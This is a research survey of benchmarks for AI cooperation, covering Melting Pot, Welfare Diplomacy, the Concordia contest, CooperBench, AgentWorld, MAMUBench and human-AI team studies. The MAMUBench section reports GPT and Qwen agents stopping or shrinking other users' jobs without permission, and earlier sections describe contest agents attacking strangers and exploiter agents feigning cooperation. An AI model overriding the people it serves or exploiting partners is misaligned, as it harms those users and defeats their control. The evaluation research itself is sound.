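*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced the design behind most later tests. Melting Pot is a set of small video-game worlds where agents harvest berries, clean a river or claim territory. A world without its inhabitants is called a substrate. The agents being tested are called focal agents, and the other inhabitants are the background population, which combines with a substrate to make a scenario. Developers may train their agents in the substrates for as long as they like, but never with the background population, so the test measures how the agents deal with strangers.

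The focal agents are a minority among strangers in visitor mode and the majority in resident mode. Leibo and colleagues compare this to the problem facing a self-driving car company that does not know whether its cars will be a small minority or the majority on the road.

The two modes expose different faults. Suppose five agents play one another in the ten-round prisoner's dilemma. A defector visiting four constant cooperators averages 50 points a match. Four defectors visited by one cooperator average 20, because they mostly play each other. Tit for tat would get 30 in both cases. But the defector's average over the two modes is 35, which is still higher than tit for tat's, so evaluators who use both modes still need to choose partners carefully.

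Melting Pot's main score is the average return of the focal agents, leaving out the strangers. Leibo and colleagues trained some agents to maximise the whole group's reward. These agents mostly scored worse than selfish ones, partly because defectors exploited them, but on average their partners did better. The researchers therefore suggested measuring the partners' returns as well. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), which enlarged the suite from over 80 scenarios to over 250, made the same suggestion.

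When the main score, focal return, is used alone, agents that attack strangers can win. *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports that the organisers of a 2023 contest ranked 23 teams by focal return on 51 unseen scenarios. The winning team wrote rules by hand for each of the four substrates instead of training its agents. According to the *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report*, its agents began the territory game with a fixed sequence of turning and firing. They treated any neighbour that did not do the same as a stranger, and attacked it if it was within reach. A video of one contest entry shows two focal agents killing the only stranger and then sharing the land.

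Teams with high scores often left the background population badly off. In their contest report, Trivedi and colleagues concluded that evaluating teams on several measures of welfare would have discouraged this. They also wished they had ranked teams separately on each substrate, because the top two teams excelled on a few and did very badly on others.

### Welfare Diplomacy

*Welfare Diplomacy*, published in October 2023, tested language models with a modified version of the board game Diplomacy. In the ordinary game, seven European powers negotiate and fight over supply centres, and the first to capture 18 wins. The players as a group have nothing to gain by cooperating. In the modified game, each player earns points every year equal to its supply centres minus its military units, and play stops after a fixed number of years. A country with five centres earns no points if it keeps five units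 and four if it keeps one. Disarming therefore earns points, but it tempts the neighbours to invade.

The researchers scored each model twice. For the first score, they had the model play all seven countries, multiplied the countries' average yearly points together, and took the seventh root. If every country averages 3 points, the score is 3. If six countries average 3.5 and the seventh gets nothing, the total is the same but the score is zero, so a group cannot score well by leaving one member with nothing.

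They then replaced one or two players with exploiters. An exploiter played as GPT-4 would until the others had few units left or three years had passed. It then switched to a program trained to win ordinary Diplomacy, and near the end of the game it disarmed again to collect points.

GPT-4 had the best score when playing with itself, but a single exploiter profited at its expense. The GPT-4 players kept disarming next to an aggressive neighbour and attributing peaceful motives to it. The constant cooperator in the first table likewise does well with copies of itself and badly against a defector. The models date from 2023 and the researchers ran only five games per condition, so the result is weak evidence about current models, but it shows why a good score among copies is not enough. The exploitation score also has a weakness, because a model might resist one exploiter and be exploited by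 a better one.

### The Concordia protocol

*Can LLM-Augmented autonomous agents cooperate?* (2024) put language-model agents into Melting Pot. The same year, many of the Melting Pot contest's organisers ran a successor contest entirely in text. They used Concordia, a Google DeepMind program for simulating social situations, which works much like a tabletop role-playing game. A language model acts as game master, describing the situation to each character, reading what the character tries to do and determining what happens next.

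Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, set out the protocol in December 2025. It has five steps:

1. The testers choose a substrate, *E*, which fixes the situation and its rules.
2. They write a background strategy, *ρ*, for the other characters. It might be naive altruism, stubbornness, or cooperating only with those who cooperate.
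3. They choose a mode, *m*. In resident mode most characters follow the focal agent's strategy, *π*, and in visitor mode most follow *ρ*.
4. They run the focal agent in this scenario without any practice. Its developers have seen other versions of the substrate, but not this one or these partners.
5. They rescale the result so that 0 is the worst score possible in the scenario and 1 is the best, and repeat the process with other scenarios.

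The overall score is then an average:

C(π) = [s(G₁, π) + s(G₂, π) + … + s(Gₙ, π)] / n

Here *n* is the number of scenarios, each *G* is a scenario combining *E*, *ρ* and *m*, and *s*(*G*, *π*) is the rescaled score of strategy *π* in that scenario. C(*π*) is high only if the agent does well across many situations and partners. Using a plain average is a choice to treat every scenario as equally important.

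The most important restriction Smith and colleagues propose is to count only scenarios in which an agent does well if and only if it takes up opportunities for mutual gain. In the ten-round prisoner's dilemma, this would rule out the constant cooperator as a partner, because defecting scores highest against it, and the constant defector, because no mutual gain is possible with it. Only tit for tat would be left, and an agent that always defects would come last with 14 points.

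But an agent that always cooperates would then score the same as one that plays tit for tat, so the restricted test could not detect gullibility. The organisers added some uncooperative partners to the final evaluation to see whether agents would adapt to them. This makes the test more realistic, but part of the score then rewards something other than achieving mutual gains.

Designers must also decide in advance what counts as cooperating. In one substrate, workers choose whether to strike for higher wages, and striking together counts as cooperation, though their employer might well consider it collusion.

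The protocol scores an agent by the share of characters who end up cooperating, whereas the contest used each agent's own returns, on the assumption that only cooperation would be rewarded in these scenarios. If that assumption fails in some scenario, the contest has the same loophole as Melting Pot.

### What the contest found

The contest drew 197 participants, and 25 teams submitted a final agent. Every agent ran on the same language model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. The teams supplied only the scaffolding, meaning the prompts, memory and other code around the model.

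The five substrates were friends choosing a pub, merchants haggling over fruit, workers considering a strike, two villages negotiating an alliance against raiders, and reality show contestants playing the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and chicken. The organisers made 14 unseen scenarios by varying the time, place and number of players.

The average score was 0.426. Agents scored close to 0.9 in one scenario but much lower in most. In *Concordia Contest* (March 2025), the Cooperative AI Foundation reported that 15 of the 25 entries had beaten the organisers' best ready-made agent. Smith and colleagues later found that only five were significantly better than their "rational agent" baseline. The counts are compatible because the baseline ranked 16th and many of the agents above it had only a small lead.

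Before the contest, the organisers labelled each scenario with the abilities it seemed to need. Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower where agents had to persuade, negotiate, coordinate, follow conventions or discourage antisocial behaviour. Smith and colleagues take this as a sign that the scenarios test those abilities. A good test would produce this result, but a small model might also do worse in these scenarios because the conversations are longer or the rules harder to follow.

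Agents lost track of their goals, made selfish choices, or said one thing and did another. In one example, a seller of bruised apples said she had paid two coins for each, offered them at one and a half, and then came down to one and a quarter. Smith and colleagues used a language model to summarise the agents' behaviour, and it described her as patient, adaptable and cooperative. If two coins was her true cost, she would lose money at either price, and a model that mistakes this for skill cannot replace a score based on outcomes.

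Two teams tried to recognise copies of their own agent or likely colluders, as the Melting Pot winner had done. Their agents finished 20th and 23rd out of 26, including the baseline. This is encouraging, although they may have done badly for other reasons.

The five leading entries and the baseline then played one another. The organisers ranked them by Elo rating, the system used in chess, which estimates strength from wins and losses. The entry that had been fourth in the first phase won, and the first-phase leader came last, behind the baseline. In the first phase the leader had been 24 points ahead of the eventual winner, which on the usual Elo scale means a 53 per cent chance of beating it. Among the finalists the former leader was 128 points behind the winner, which means a 32 per cent chance. Three other ranking methods gave the same winner but put the former leader fourth of the six.

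The small first-phase lead may have been partly luck, but a difference between the agents could also explain the reversal. The former leader's scaffolding chose whichever "expert" personality seemed best for countering its opponents, whereas the winner's looked for common ground while still considering its own profit. Choosing a personality to counter opponents might work better against the organisers' characters than against other strong entries.

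Some participants said their agents had scored much higher on the public scenarios than on the unseen ones, so the low average may reflect agents fitted too closely to the public scenarios. The average also describes only one small model from 2024. Google DeepMind released version 2.0 of the Concordia library in August 2025, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation.

### General intelligence

An agent can score well because it is good at the game rather than at cooperating. Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, looked for this in the Melting Pot contest. They used labels showing which cooperative abilities each scenario demanded, and estimated each entry's strength at each ability. They also estimated a "base chance", how well the entry does when an ability is not demanded. They predicted an entry's score in a scenario by multiplying one factor for each ability,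 using the entry's strength if the scenario demanded that ability and its base chance if not.

Suppose there are two possible demands. Entry A has a base chance of 0.9 and an ability of 0.5 at both, while entry B has a base chance of 0.7 and an ability of 0.6.

| Scenario demands | Entry A | Entry B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither ability | 0.81 | 0.49 |
| One ability | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Both abilities | 0.25 | 0.36 |
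| Average | 0.50 | 0.42 |

Entry B has more of both cooperative abilities, but Entry A has the higher average score because it does so much better in scenarios that do not require them.

The contest had a similar pattern. High-scoring entries had higher base chances, and some lower-scoring ones were better at reciprocity and at following conventions. This evidence is only suggestive, because several of the 16 demands always appeared together, so no analysis could separate their effects, and others were rare. Tešić and colleagues kept only seven, after dropping duplicates and demands that were not associated with lower scores. For some entries, the method's predictions were too poor to use.

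A more direct control gives the agent the same problem without the need to cooperate. In the van sale, testers could tell one agent everything Ana knows and everything Ben knows, then ask it for the best deal. If the agent proposes the later handover in this test but misses it when negotiating, it can do the arithmetic but lacks some skill in dealing with a partner. For agents that share work, a related control is to have one agent do the whole team's job.

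As a simpler check, *Welfare Diplomacy* recorded how often each model produced readable output and legal moves, and how many supply centres the players had claimed. A model that cannot give a legal order will reach few agreements, whatever its cooperative skill.

### Prompts and famous games

All the Concordia entries used the same language model, so the differences between them came from scaffolding or luck. Among the 20 teams that answered a survey, those who rated themselves better programmers tended to finish higher (a correlation of 0.81), while those who rated themselves better at game theory tended to finish slightly lower. These figures are rough because the sample is small, but they suggest that the contest partly measured software engineering skill.

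One score therefore shouldn't be treated as a fixed property of a model. Suppose model A scores 0.40 with a plain prompt and 0.55 with a careful one, while model B scores 0.50 and 0.52. Model B scores higher with the plain prompt, but model A scores higher with the careful one. Testers can run every model with every scaffold and several wordings of each scenario, then report the spread as well as the average.

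Evaluators can also separate skill from disposition by changing the wording of an agent's instructions. If the agent's score jumps when it is told to look for mutual gains, it already had the ability but wasn't using it. If the score stays low, the agent probably lacks the ability.

Tilli's worry that models already know the prisoner's dilemma from training also applies to Concordia's reality show, which uses three of the most famous games. *Welfare Diplomacy* likewise warns that models may have seen test material in training, and that developers may tune models to a benchmark until they look more cooperative in tests than they are in use.

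One control changes the story but keeps the payoffs, and another does the reverse. For example, if the reward for defecting against a cooperator falls from 5 to 2, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt. An agent that still defects against a cooperator because the story mentions two prisoners is relying on its memory of the original game.

### The choice of partners

Keeping the partners secret stops developers from tailoring agents to them, but it does not make the partners a fair sample. Testers could choose the mix of partners before seeing any results and justify it by the partners an agent is likely to meet. They could also publish a separate score for each kind of partner so that readers could apply their own weights. A company whose agent will mostly meet loyal, capable agents needs different information from one whose agent will deal with fraudsters.

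Evaluations should report partners' returns alongside the agent's own. In the ten-round game, this would show that the defector earned 50 points but left its partner with nothing, and that the constant cooperator was giving points away.

Testers can check the design by entering a few agents whose behaviour they already know, such as an exploiter, a constant cooperator and a conditional cooperator like tit for tat. If the exploiter wins, some scenarios reward taking advantage of others. If the constant cooperator ties for first, the partners are too cooperative. If the Melting Pot organisers had entered a hand-written agent that attacked strangers, they might have found the loophole before the contestants did.

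The obstacle to doing all this is the number of games required. Four models, three wordings, five kinds of partner and 14 scenarios make 840 combinations, or 4,200 games at five games each. An evaluation could use fewer games by starting with the controls most likely to change the ranking, which in both contests would have meant varying the partners.

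## Measuring cooperation among agents that share work

Melting Pot and the Concordia contest place an agent among unfamiliar agents. A second approach is to give a team of agents a job that one agent could do alone and measure how much worse the team does. Developers already divide work among agents. Anthropic, for instance, had 45 agents search 15 open-source projects for security flaws while sharing a forum.

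Researchers call the single agent that does the whole job a coordinator, and its result is the coordinator baseline. The loss from dividing the work is then:

loss = coordinator's score − team's score

If a coordinator completes 80 per cent of the jobs and a team running on the same model completes 60 per cent, the loss is 20 percentage points. The difficulty of the jobs alone cannot explain this loss, because the coordinator can do them with the same model.

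But the loss also reflects things other than cooperative skill. A coordinator starts with all the information, whereas a team has to pass it around. Two people who each know half of a phone number and cannot talk will be unable to dial it, however good they are at cooperating. A team might also do badly because messages arrive late or because its members misunderstand their jobs. It may also use more or less computing power than the coordinator. In *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, Kim, Gu and colleagues control for computing power by holding prompts, tools and computing budgets constant and changing only how the agents coordinate.

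### CooperBench

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains 652 programming tasks built from 12 open-source libraries. Two agents start with the same code, and each adds a different feature in its own copy. They can message each other at any time but cannot see each other's changes. Software then merges the two versions, and the pair succeeds only if the merged program passes the tests for both features. The coordinator adds both features itself. The features average 52 changed lines, and the researchers checked that all the features could work together.

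The benchmark appeared in January 2026 with results for five models. These success rates come from the paper's counts of completed tasks:

| Model | One agent | Two agents | Loss in points | Share of score lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.3% | 28.1% | 20.2 | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.1% | 25.8% | 21.3 | 45% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36.2% | 14.0% | 22.2 | 61% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 21.6% | 13.3% | 8.3 | 38% |
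| Qwen3-30B | 6.3% | 4.6% | 1.7 | 27% |

Khatua and colleagues call this fall the "curse of coordination". They report it as 30 per cent on average, about 50 per cent for the three leading models, and 41 per cent when every level of difficulty counts equally. The fall is smallest for Qwen3-30B, but only because that model could rarely do the job alone. A small fall is therefore not evidence of cooperative skill unless the coordinator does well.

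To find the causes, the researchers read the records of 50 failures. In 42 per cent, one agent had clearly said what it was doing, but the other acted as if it had not been told. In 32 per cent, an agent did not do what it had promised. In the remaining 26 per cent, the agents communicated poorly, for example by leaving a direct question unanswered.

Preventing the agents from sending messages made almost no difference to their success rate, which was 27.9 per cent for GPT-5 pairs in both conditions. Messages helped agents avoid editing the same lines, but not agree on what the code should do. In one case, two agents were extending a function that sorts items into groups. One was adding an option, meant to be off by default, to treat "CA" and "ca" as different. The other was adding an option to reverse the order. They exchanged ten messages, totalling more than 3,000 words, mostly about who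 would edit which lines. The second agent reported that the first option was on by default, and neither noticed the mistake.

Larger teams did worse on a set of 46 tasks, with success falling from 68.6 per cent with two agents to 46.5 per cent with three and 30.0 per cent with four. Some of this fall may have happened simply because more features had to pass. If each extra agent added one required feature, and features passed or failed independently, success would have fallen to about 57 per cent with three agents and 47 per cent with four. The actual fall was steeper, so coordination probably did get harder.

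### Whether newer models lose less

Other researchers have since run newer models on CooperBench. *Relic* (2026), which describes a system for teams of agents that write their own working rules, reports that one GPT-5.5 agent completed 55.5 per cent of the tasks and a pair completed 50.5 per cent. But agents in these pairs could fetch each other's code, which the original pairs could not, so the newer model may not be the only reason the gap was just 5 points. CooperBench (2026) reported in May that fetching code also caused a new kind of failure, in which both agents sometimes fetched each other's work and submitted the same solution, with one of the features missing.

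When one GPT-5.5 agent led the other, the team completed 61.8 per cent of the tasks, more than the single agent did. Of 47 tasks, a single Claude Opus 4.6 agent completed 26, an ordinary pair completed 13, and a pair using *Relic*'s system completed 28.

*Relic* also reports flaws in 183 of the 652 tasks. In one, the tests required a feature to handle a file format that the instructions never mentioned. Leaving out the flawed tasks raises GPT-5.5's scores to 66.3 per cent alone and 59.1 per cent in pairs. The loss from working in pairs grows slightly, to 7 points, so the flawed tasks do not explain it.

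A harder benchmark appeared in November 2026. Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, gave two agents requests from different programmers. Some requests clashed. One programmer might want a list sorted without regard to capital letters, for example, while another wanted it in descending order, and both changes affected the same line. A single piece of code could satisfy both, but simply combining two separate solutions would not work. Other requests were linked, so that the two pieces of code had to fit together. Claude Opus 4.8 had these success rates:

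| Arrangement | Clashing requests | Linked requests |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% |
| Two agents taking turns | 54% | 77% |
| Two agents at once, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% |
| Two agents at once, told about each other | 26% | 60% |
| Two agents at once, best messaging system | 32% | 77% |

The fall from 62 to 16 per cent is weak evidence about cooperative skill, because neither agent knew that it had a partner. The messaging result is a fairer test, and it still shows a loss of 30 points when requests clash. When the agents take turns, the second can see the first one's code and build on it, and the loss falls to 8 points. Most of the loss therefore comes from working at the same time. Turns would be impractical for hundreds of agents, since each would have to wait for all the others.

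Mediratta and colleagues also distinguished programming errors from coordination failures by testing each agent's half of the work alone. When a single agent failed, the cause was a programming error 92 per cent of the time. In 58 per cent of the cases where two agents working at once failed on clashing requests, both halves passed their own tests but no way of combining them worked.

Some evidence suggests that stronger models cope better with larger teams. In *CoCoBench* (2026), which tests planning by agents with simulated bodies, average success fell from 48.8 per cent with two agents to 43.1 per cent with four. The scores of GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 4.8 remained comparatively stable, while those of weaker models fell more sharply.

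### AgentWorld

*AgentWorld* (Shu, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) is a benchmark that puts teams of 3 to 20 agents into an online role-playing game. It has 100 human-written tasks. In one, miners dig up ore and coal, a smelter turns these into iron bars, and smiths forge the bars into weapons. Each agent has its own skills, equipment and starting place, and takes one action per round, such as gathering, crafting, handing over goods or sending a chat message. The team has between 25 and 55 rounds.

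Gemini 3 Flash completed 52.0 per cent of the tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 45.0 per cent, GPT-5 Mini 36.0 per cent and DeepSeek R1-70B 20.0 per cent. The first three are their companies' smaller models and the fourth is old, so these scores do not measure what the strongest models can do. Shu and colleagues also report results for Muse-Glimmer-30B and Gemma 4 26B, which are also small.

A team can succeed while most of its members waste their time. The researchers therefore also measure what share of a team's actions helped it to succeed:

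1. A language model reads the record of a completed task and marks the actions that directly achieved the goal.
2. It works backwards one round at a time, marking every action that helped to make an already marked action possible.
3. The score is the number of marked actions divided by the number of all actions. A failed task scores zero.

In the simplest task, a lumberjack, a woodworker and a wizard have to make a magic staff from five sticks and a bead. The judge first marks the wizard's crafting of the staff, then the earlier steps of handing over the sticks, carving them and gathering the logs. A message that helped the woodworker know when the wizard was ready would count, but asking for sticks after the staff was finished would not. In one run, 12 of the team's 27 actions counted, for a score of 44.4 per cent.

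This measure counts every failed task as zero, even if the team did most of the work. It is therefore misleading to conclude, as Shu and colleagues do from Gemini 3 Flash's average of 0.320, that less than a third of its actions contributed to success. On the tasks it completed, 61 per cent of Gemini's actions helped, compared with 65 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 57 per cent for GPT-5 Mini. DeepSeek's average implies about 63 per cent. The models therefore wasted similar shares of their actions when they succeeded, and the differences in their overall averages mostly reflect how often they succeeded.

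The judge's individual decisions seem fairly reliable, since a person who checked 84 of them agreed with 69. Judges from three companies also ranked the models in the same order, but that is weaker evidence because the success rates alone would produce that ranking. A measure that did not depend on success would be more informative. *When Agents Coordinate* (2026) is a step toward such a measure. It records the messages that coding agents send and the files they read and write as links in a network.

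In AgentWorld's coordinator baseline, one Gemini 3 Flash agent with every role and item completed only 28.6 per cent of the tasks. Surprisingly, dividing the work seems to have raised the score by 23 points. The single agent's figure equals 10 out of 35, so it may come from a smaller set of 35 tasks, on which teams scored 54.3 per cent. But the single agent may have run out of time, because it presumably gets one action per round while a team of ten gets ten, and the designers set the time limits by watching teams. The researchers could separate this effect from the benefits of cooperation by giving the single agent as many actions as the whole team.

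Communication mattered much more here than in CooperBench. Without chat, Gemini's success rate was 22.9 per cent. Letting one agent see every message and direct the others raised it to 60.0 per cent. Sending more messages did not always improve results. GPT-5 Mini sent 44 messages per task, while Gemini sent only 11.

### A team whose members serve different people

The agents in AgentWorld share one goal. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studies agents that each serve a different user, which makes the setting mixed-motive. Its benchmark, MAMUBench, dates from autumn 2026. The paper compares three setups: a coordinator that serves every user, a team of agents that can exchange messages, and a "silent" team that cannot.

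In one environment, between 4 and 16 researchers each ask an agent to run a set of computing jobs overnight. They share a budget that is too small for all the jobs. In one example, four users want 288 million tokens' worth of work and have 100 million to spend. The agents therefore have to work out which jobs matter most and drop the others. The score is the value of the finished jobs as a share of the best possible result:

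| Model | Coordinator | Team with messages | Silent team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 64% | 30% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% | 2% |

When the work is divided, Opus 5 loses more points than Sonnet 5 (34 against 20) but a smaller share of its coordinator's score (53 per cent against 63 per cent). Which model cooperates better depends on whether the loss is measured in points or as a share of that score.

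Many agents in the larger teams did nothing. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 per cent in teams of 4 to 10 per cent in teams of 16. That is fewer than two active agents in a team of 16, compared with two or three in a team of 4. For GPT-5.6-sol, the share fell from 82 to 25 per cent. Agents in larger teams also spent more of the budget on jobs they never finished, the behaviour most closely associated with low scores.

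GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times and Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. A benchmark that counts only the group's total can therefore reward an agent for overriding the people it is supposed to cooperate with.

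Paliskara and colleagues then added a leader, an extra agent with no jobs of its own, to the Claude teams. Every version of the leader helped at every team size. When they also told the leader to rank jobs by value, teams with four or eight users did better than the coordinator, though the largest teams still did not. This suggests that the leaderless teams lacked an agent that took responsibility for the whole budget.

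Results from a second environment support this. Four agents each want to fix a fault in a program before a release deadline, but they have time to test and merge only some of the fixes. Opus 5 teams achieved 81 per cent of the best possible value, and their coordinator achieved 92 per cent. Teams reached 97 per cent once every agent knew the release manager's priorities and a leader began by announcing which fix to drop. Opus 5 teams that knew the priorities did about as well without the leader.

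A leader did not help when agents placed a group food order or made a group booking. One user in each group had a special request, such as ordering only a side dish, and coordinators honoured it about twice as often as teams. The other agents nearly always sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but in a third to a half of cases that agent had not received the message when it checked out. The researchers reran the failed attempts with software that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 teams then honoured the request 73 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent in a rerun without the block. Many of the failures came from how the system delivered messages, and a more skilful agent could have avoided them only by pausing to check for messages.

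### The clinic

The last environment is a medical clinic with a full calendar. Urgent patients call during the morning, and each needs an appointment before a deadline. To make room, an agent has to move a routine appointment to another time and tell the patient. An urgent patient counts as a success only if they get an appointment in time and the patient who was moved gets a new one. Teams have one agent for each of 17 to 52 callers.

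In half of the 24 scenarios, a single call contains all the facts that show a patient's case is urgent. In the other half, those facts are spread over two to five calls, so agents may have to combine them. The table gives percentage success rates for coordinators and for teams that could exchange messages.

| Model | One call: coordinator | One call: team | Scattered: coordinator | Scattered: team |
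|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 83.3 | 71.1 | 84.6 | 70.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.7 | 85.2 | 59.6 | 44.8 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 96.8 | 92.8 | 92.6 | 56.9 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 89.9 | 89.6 | 70.2 | 44.9 |
| Qwen3.8-max | 92.1 | 82.5 | 76.3 | 67.9 |

This design helps to show where the loss comes from. GPT-5.6-sol loses only 4 points when the facts arrive together but 36 when they are scattered, so its main difficulty is sharing information or acting on what others have shared. Opus 5 loses 12 points when the facts arrive together and 14 when they are scattered, so scattering them makes little difference to its score. In 80 per cent of the scattered cases that Opus 5 teams missed, at least one agent had all the facts by the end. Opus 5 teams did better when they could not send messages, scoring 81.0 per cent compared with 69.5 per cent, although they could still read shared patient notes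 and the calendar.

When Opus 5 agents missed a patient, they usually booked the patient on a later day and left the routine appointment in place. Sonnet 5 agents more often suggested a waiting list, self-care or the emergency department. An agent acting for one patient might reasonably hesitate to move someone else's appointment, but the clinic's rules were meant to discourage these alternatives.

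Paliskara and colleagues gave every agent in the Claude teams three further instructions: to direct urgent patients only to a same-day visit, to act on information about a patient even if it came from another caller, and to make the booking before ending the call. Success across all 24 scenarios rose from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent for Opus 5, well above its coordinator's 84.3 per cent. For Sonnet 5 it rose from 65.3 to 91.8 per cent, compared with 74.2 per cent for its coordinator.

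The agents could therefore already do the work together, and at least part of the gap lay in how they understood their duties. For Opus 5, the stricter booking rule probably accounted for most of the difference, because results stayed within two points of each other when the researchers combined it with three different sets of additional instructions. That rule concerns what an agent owes its own patient and has little to do with coordination. For Sonnet 5, telling agents to act on what they heard from other callers made a further difference of about 9 points.

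The comparison with the coordinator favors the teams, because the coordinator ran without the new instructions, which might have helped it too. The researchers also wrote the instructions after studying how the teams failed. Agents that meet in an unfamiliar setting will have no one to write such instructions for them and would need to work out for themselves when to move a stranger's appointment.

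It is also unclear how well the remedy would work for other models. The researchers tested it only on Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, not on GPT-5.6-sol, which lost the most when the facts were scattered. They had not released MAMUBench when their paper appeared, and stronger models have come out since.

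## Measuring cooperation between AI systems and people

The agents in MAMUBench served people but cooperated only with one another. Writing a message takes people time and effort, so they write less than agents do and leave more unsaid. They also vary more. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) found that human players differed widely in how readily they cooperated, while groups of simulated players were often more alike.

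People also adapt to an agent while it adapts to them. For example, if a person and an agent choose different recipes and each then switches to the other's, they will still be making different dishes. People judge an agent as well as work with it, and they may stop using one they find tiresome, however good its results are.

### Three ways to score a team

Suppose Dora, a bookkeeper, checks 100 invoices that each contain one mistake. She tries two AI programs, then rates each from 1 to 7 on helpfulness, ease of use and whether she would use it again.

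| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes the program finds alone | 75 | 50 |
| Mistakes Dora finds alone | 60 | 60 |
| Team's score | 72 | 68 |
| Gain over Dora alone | 12 | 8 |
| Gain over the better of the two | −3 | 8 |
| Dora's average rating | (4 + 3 + 5) / 3 = 4 | (6 + 7 + 5) / 3 = 6 |

Suppose Dora checks invoices for a firm and can work with either of two AI programs, A or B. She gets a higher team score with A, but the firm would catch even more mistakes by letting A work alone. If the law requires a person to check every invoice, pairing Dora with A is the better choice. Dora prefers B, which might mean that B is a good partner or only that it flatters her.

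The gain over the better partner is the strictest of these measures, but it depends on how good the program is alone. A program that found all 100 mistakes by itself could never show a gain, so it helps to know what the team could have achieved. If Dora and the program miss mistakes independently, at least one of them would notice 90 of the mistakes when she works with A, and 80 when she works with B. The teams found 18 and 12 fewer than that.

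### Whether people and AI do better together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It expressed differences in performance in standard deviations to compare studies with different scoring systems. Teams of a person and an AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people working alone, but 0.23 worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

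The result depended on which partner was stronger. Teams gained 0.46 over the better partner when that was the person and lost 0.54 when it was the AI. Two tasks from one of the experiments show the difference:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the AI, and the results are consistent with this. If the partners' mistakes were independent, at least one partner would have been right about 88 per cent of the time on reviews and 95 per cent on birds, so each team could have beaten its better partner by 14 or 15 percentage points. The bird team beat its better partner by 9 points, while the review team fell 4 points short of its better partner.

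The same pattern appears in studies of newer AI systems. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, had AI agents find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. Teams of people and AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.35. The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because most experiments did not test the AI alone. The margins of error in the earlier and newer analyses overlap, so the larger loss in the newer one does not show that teamwork has got worse.

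The way researchers run these experiments may be part of the problem. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that only 10 included conditions where participants learned whether their answers had been right. Without that feedback, people can hardly find out when to trust the AI. When the AI explained its advice, teams without feedback did 0.31 worse than the better partner, and teams with feedback did 0.30 better, though the second estimate is very uncertain. None of the experiments varied feedback deliberately, so something else about these studies could explain the difference.

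### Skill at working with AI

Most of those experiments gave people advice that they could accept or ignore. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) analysed data from 667 people who could instead converse with the AI. Participants answered multiple-choice questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning, usually three alone and then nine with either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B.

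The analysis uses a standard formula from educational testing:

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

Riedl and Weidmann assigned each person two ability scores, one for working alone and one for working with AI, and assigned each question a difficulty for each condition. Suppose two people both have an ability of 0 alone, but 0.5 and 1.5 with AI. On a question whose difficulty is 0 in both conditions, each has a 50 per cent chance of answering correctly alone, but their chances with AI are 62 and 82 per cent.

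This model predicted held-out answers better than a model with a single ability per person. The correlation between ability alone and ability with AI was 0.34, or 0.64 among people who had answered six questions alone. The second figure is probably the better estimate, because three questions are too few to measure a person's ability well. Even so, the people who did best alone did not always do best with AI.

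Good collaborators may have paid more attention than others to what information the AI had. Language models rated people's messages for signs of this attention, and people with higher ratings did better with AI but not clearly better alone. Riedl and Weidmann warn that they cannot show that this attention caused the better results, since a clear message might get a good answer whatever its writer was thinking.

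People scored about 24 percentage points higher with GPT-4o and 16 points higher with Llama. Riedl and Weidmann call this synergy, although it is a gain over the person alone rather than over the better partner. But on average, teams with either model also beat the better partner, unlike most teams in the meta-analyses. Conversation may be the reason, because people improved even on questions the AI could not solve alone. In an older dataset where the AI only gave one-way advice, teams did worse than people alone on every question the AI got wrong.

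The models' own results are harder to interpret. GPT-4o answered 71 per cent of the questions correctly alone and Llama 39 per cent, but this 32-point gap shrank to about 6 points when people worked with the models. Riedl and Weidmann conclude that a model that fails most questions alone can be nearly as good a collaborator as a stronger one. However, much of the narrowing would occur even if the two models were equally good at conversation. People got 55.5 per cent right without help, so if a team succeeded whenever either partner would have, and their mistakes were independent, the gap would shrink to 14 points. Only the further drop from 14 points to about 6 could reflect Llama's skill as a partner.

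Both models are old, and current models can answer most such questions alone, so a person can add much less. The method would suit current models if the questions were harder. It estimates each model's contribution while adjusting for the skill of the people it worked with, which is close to what a test of cooperative skill should do.

### Who depends on whom

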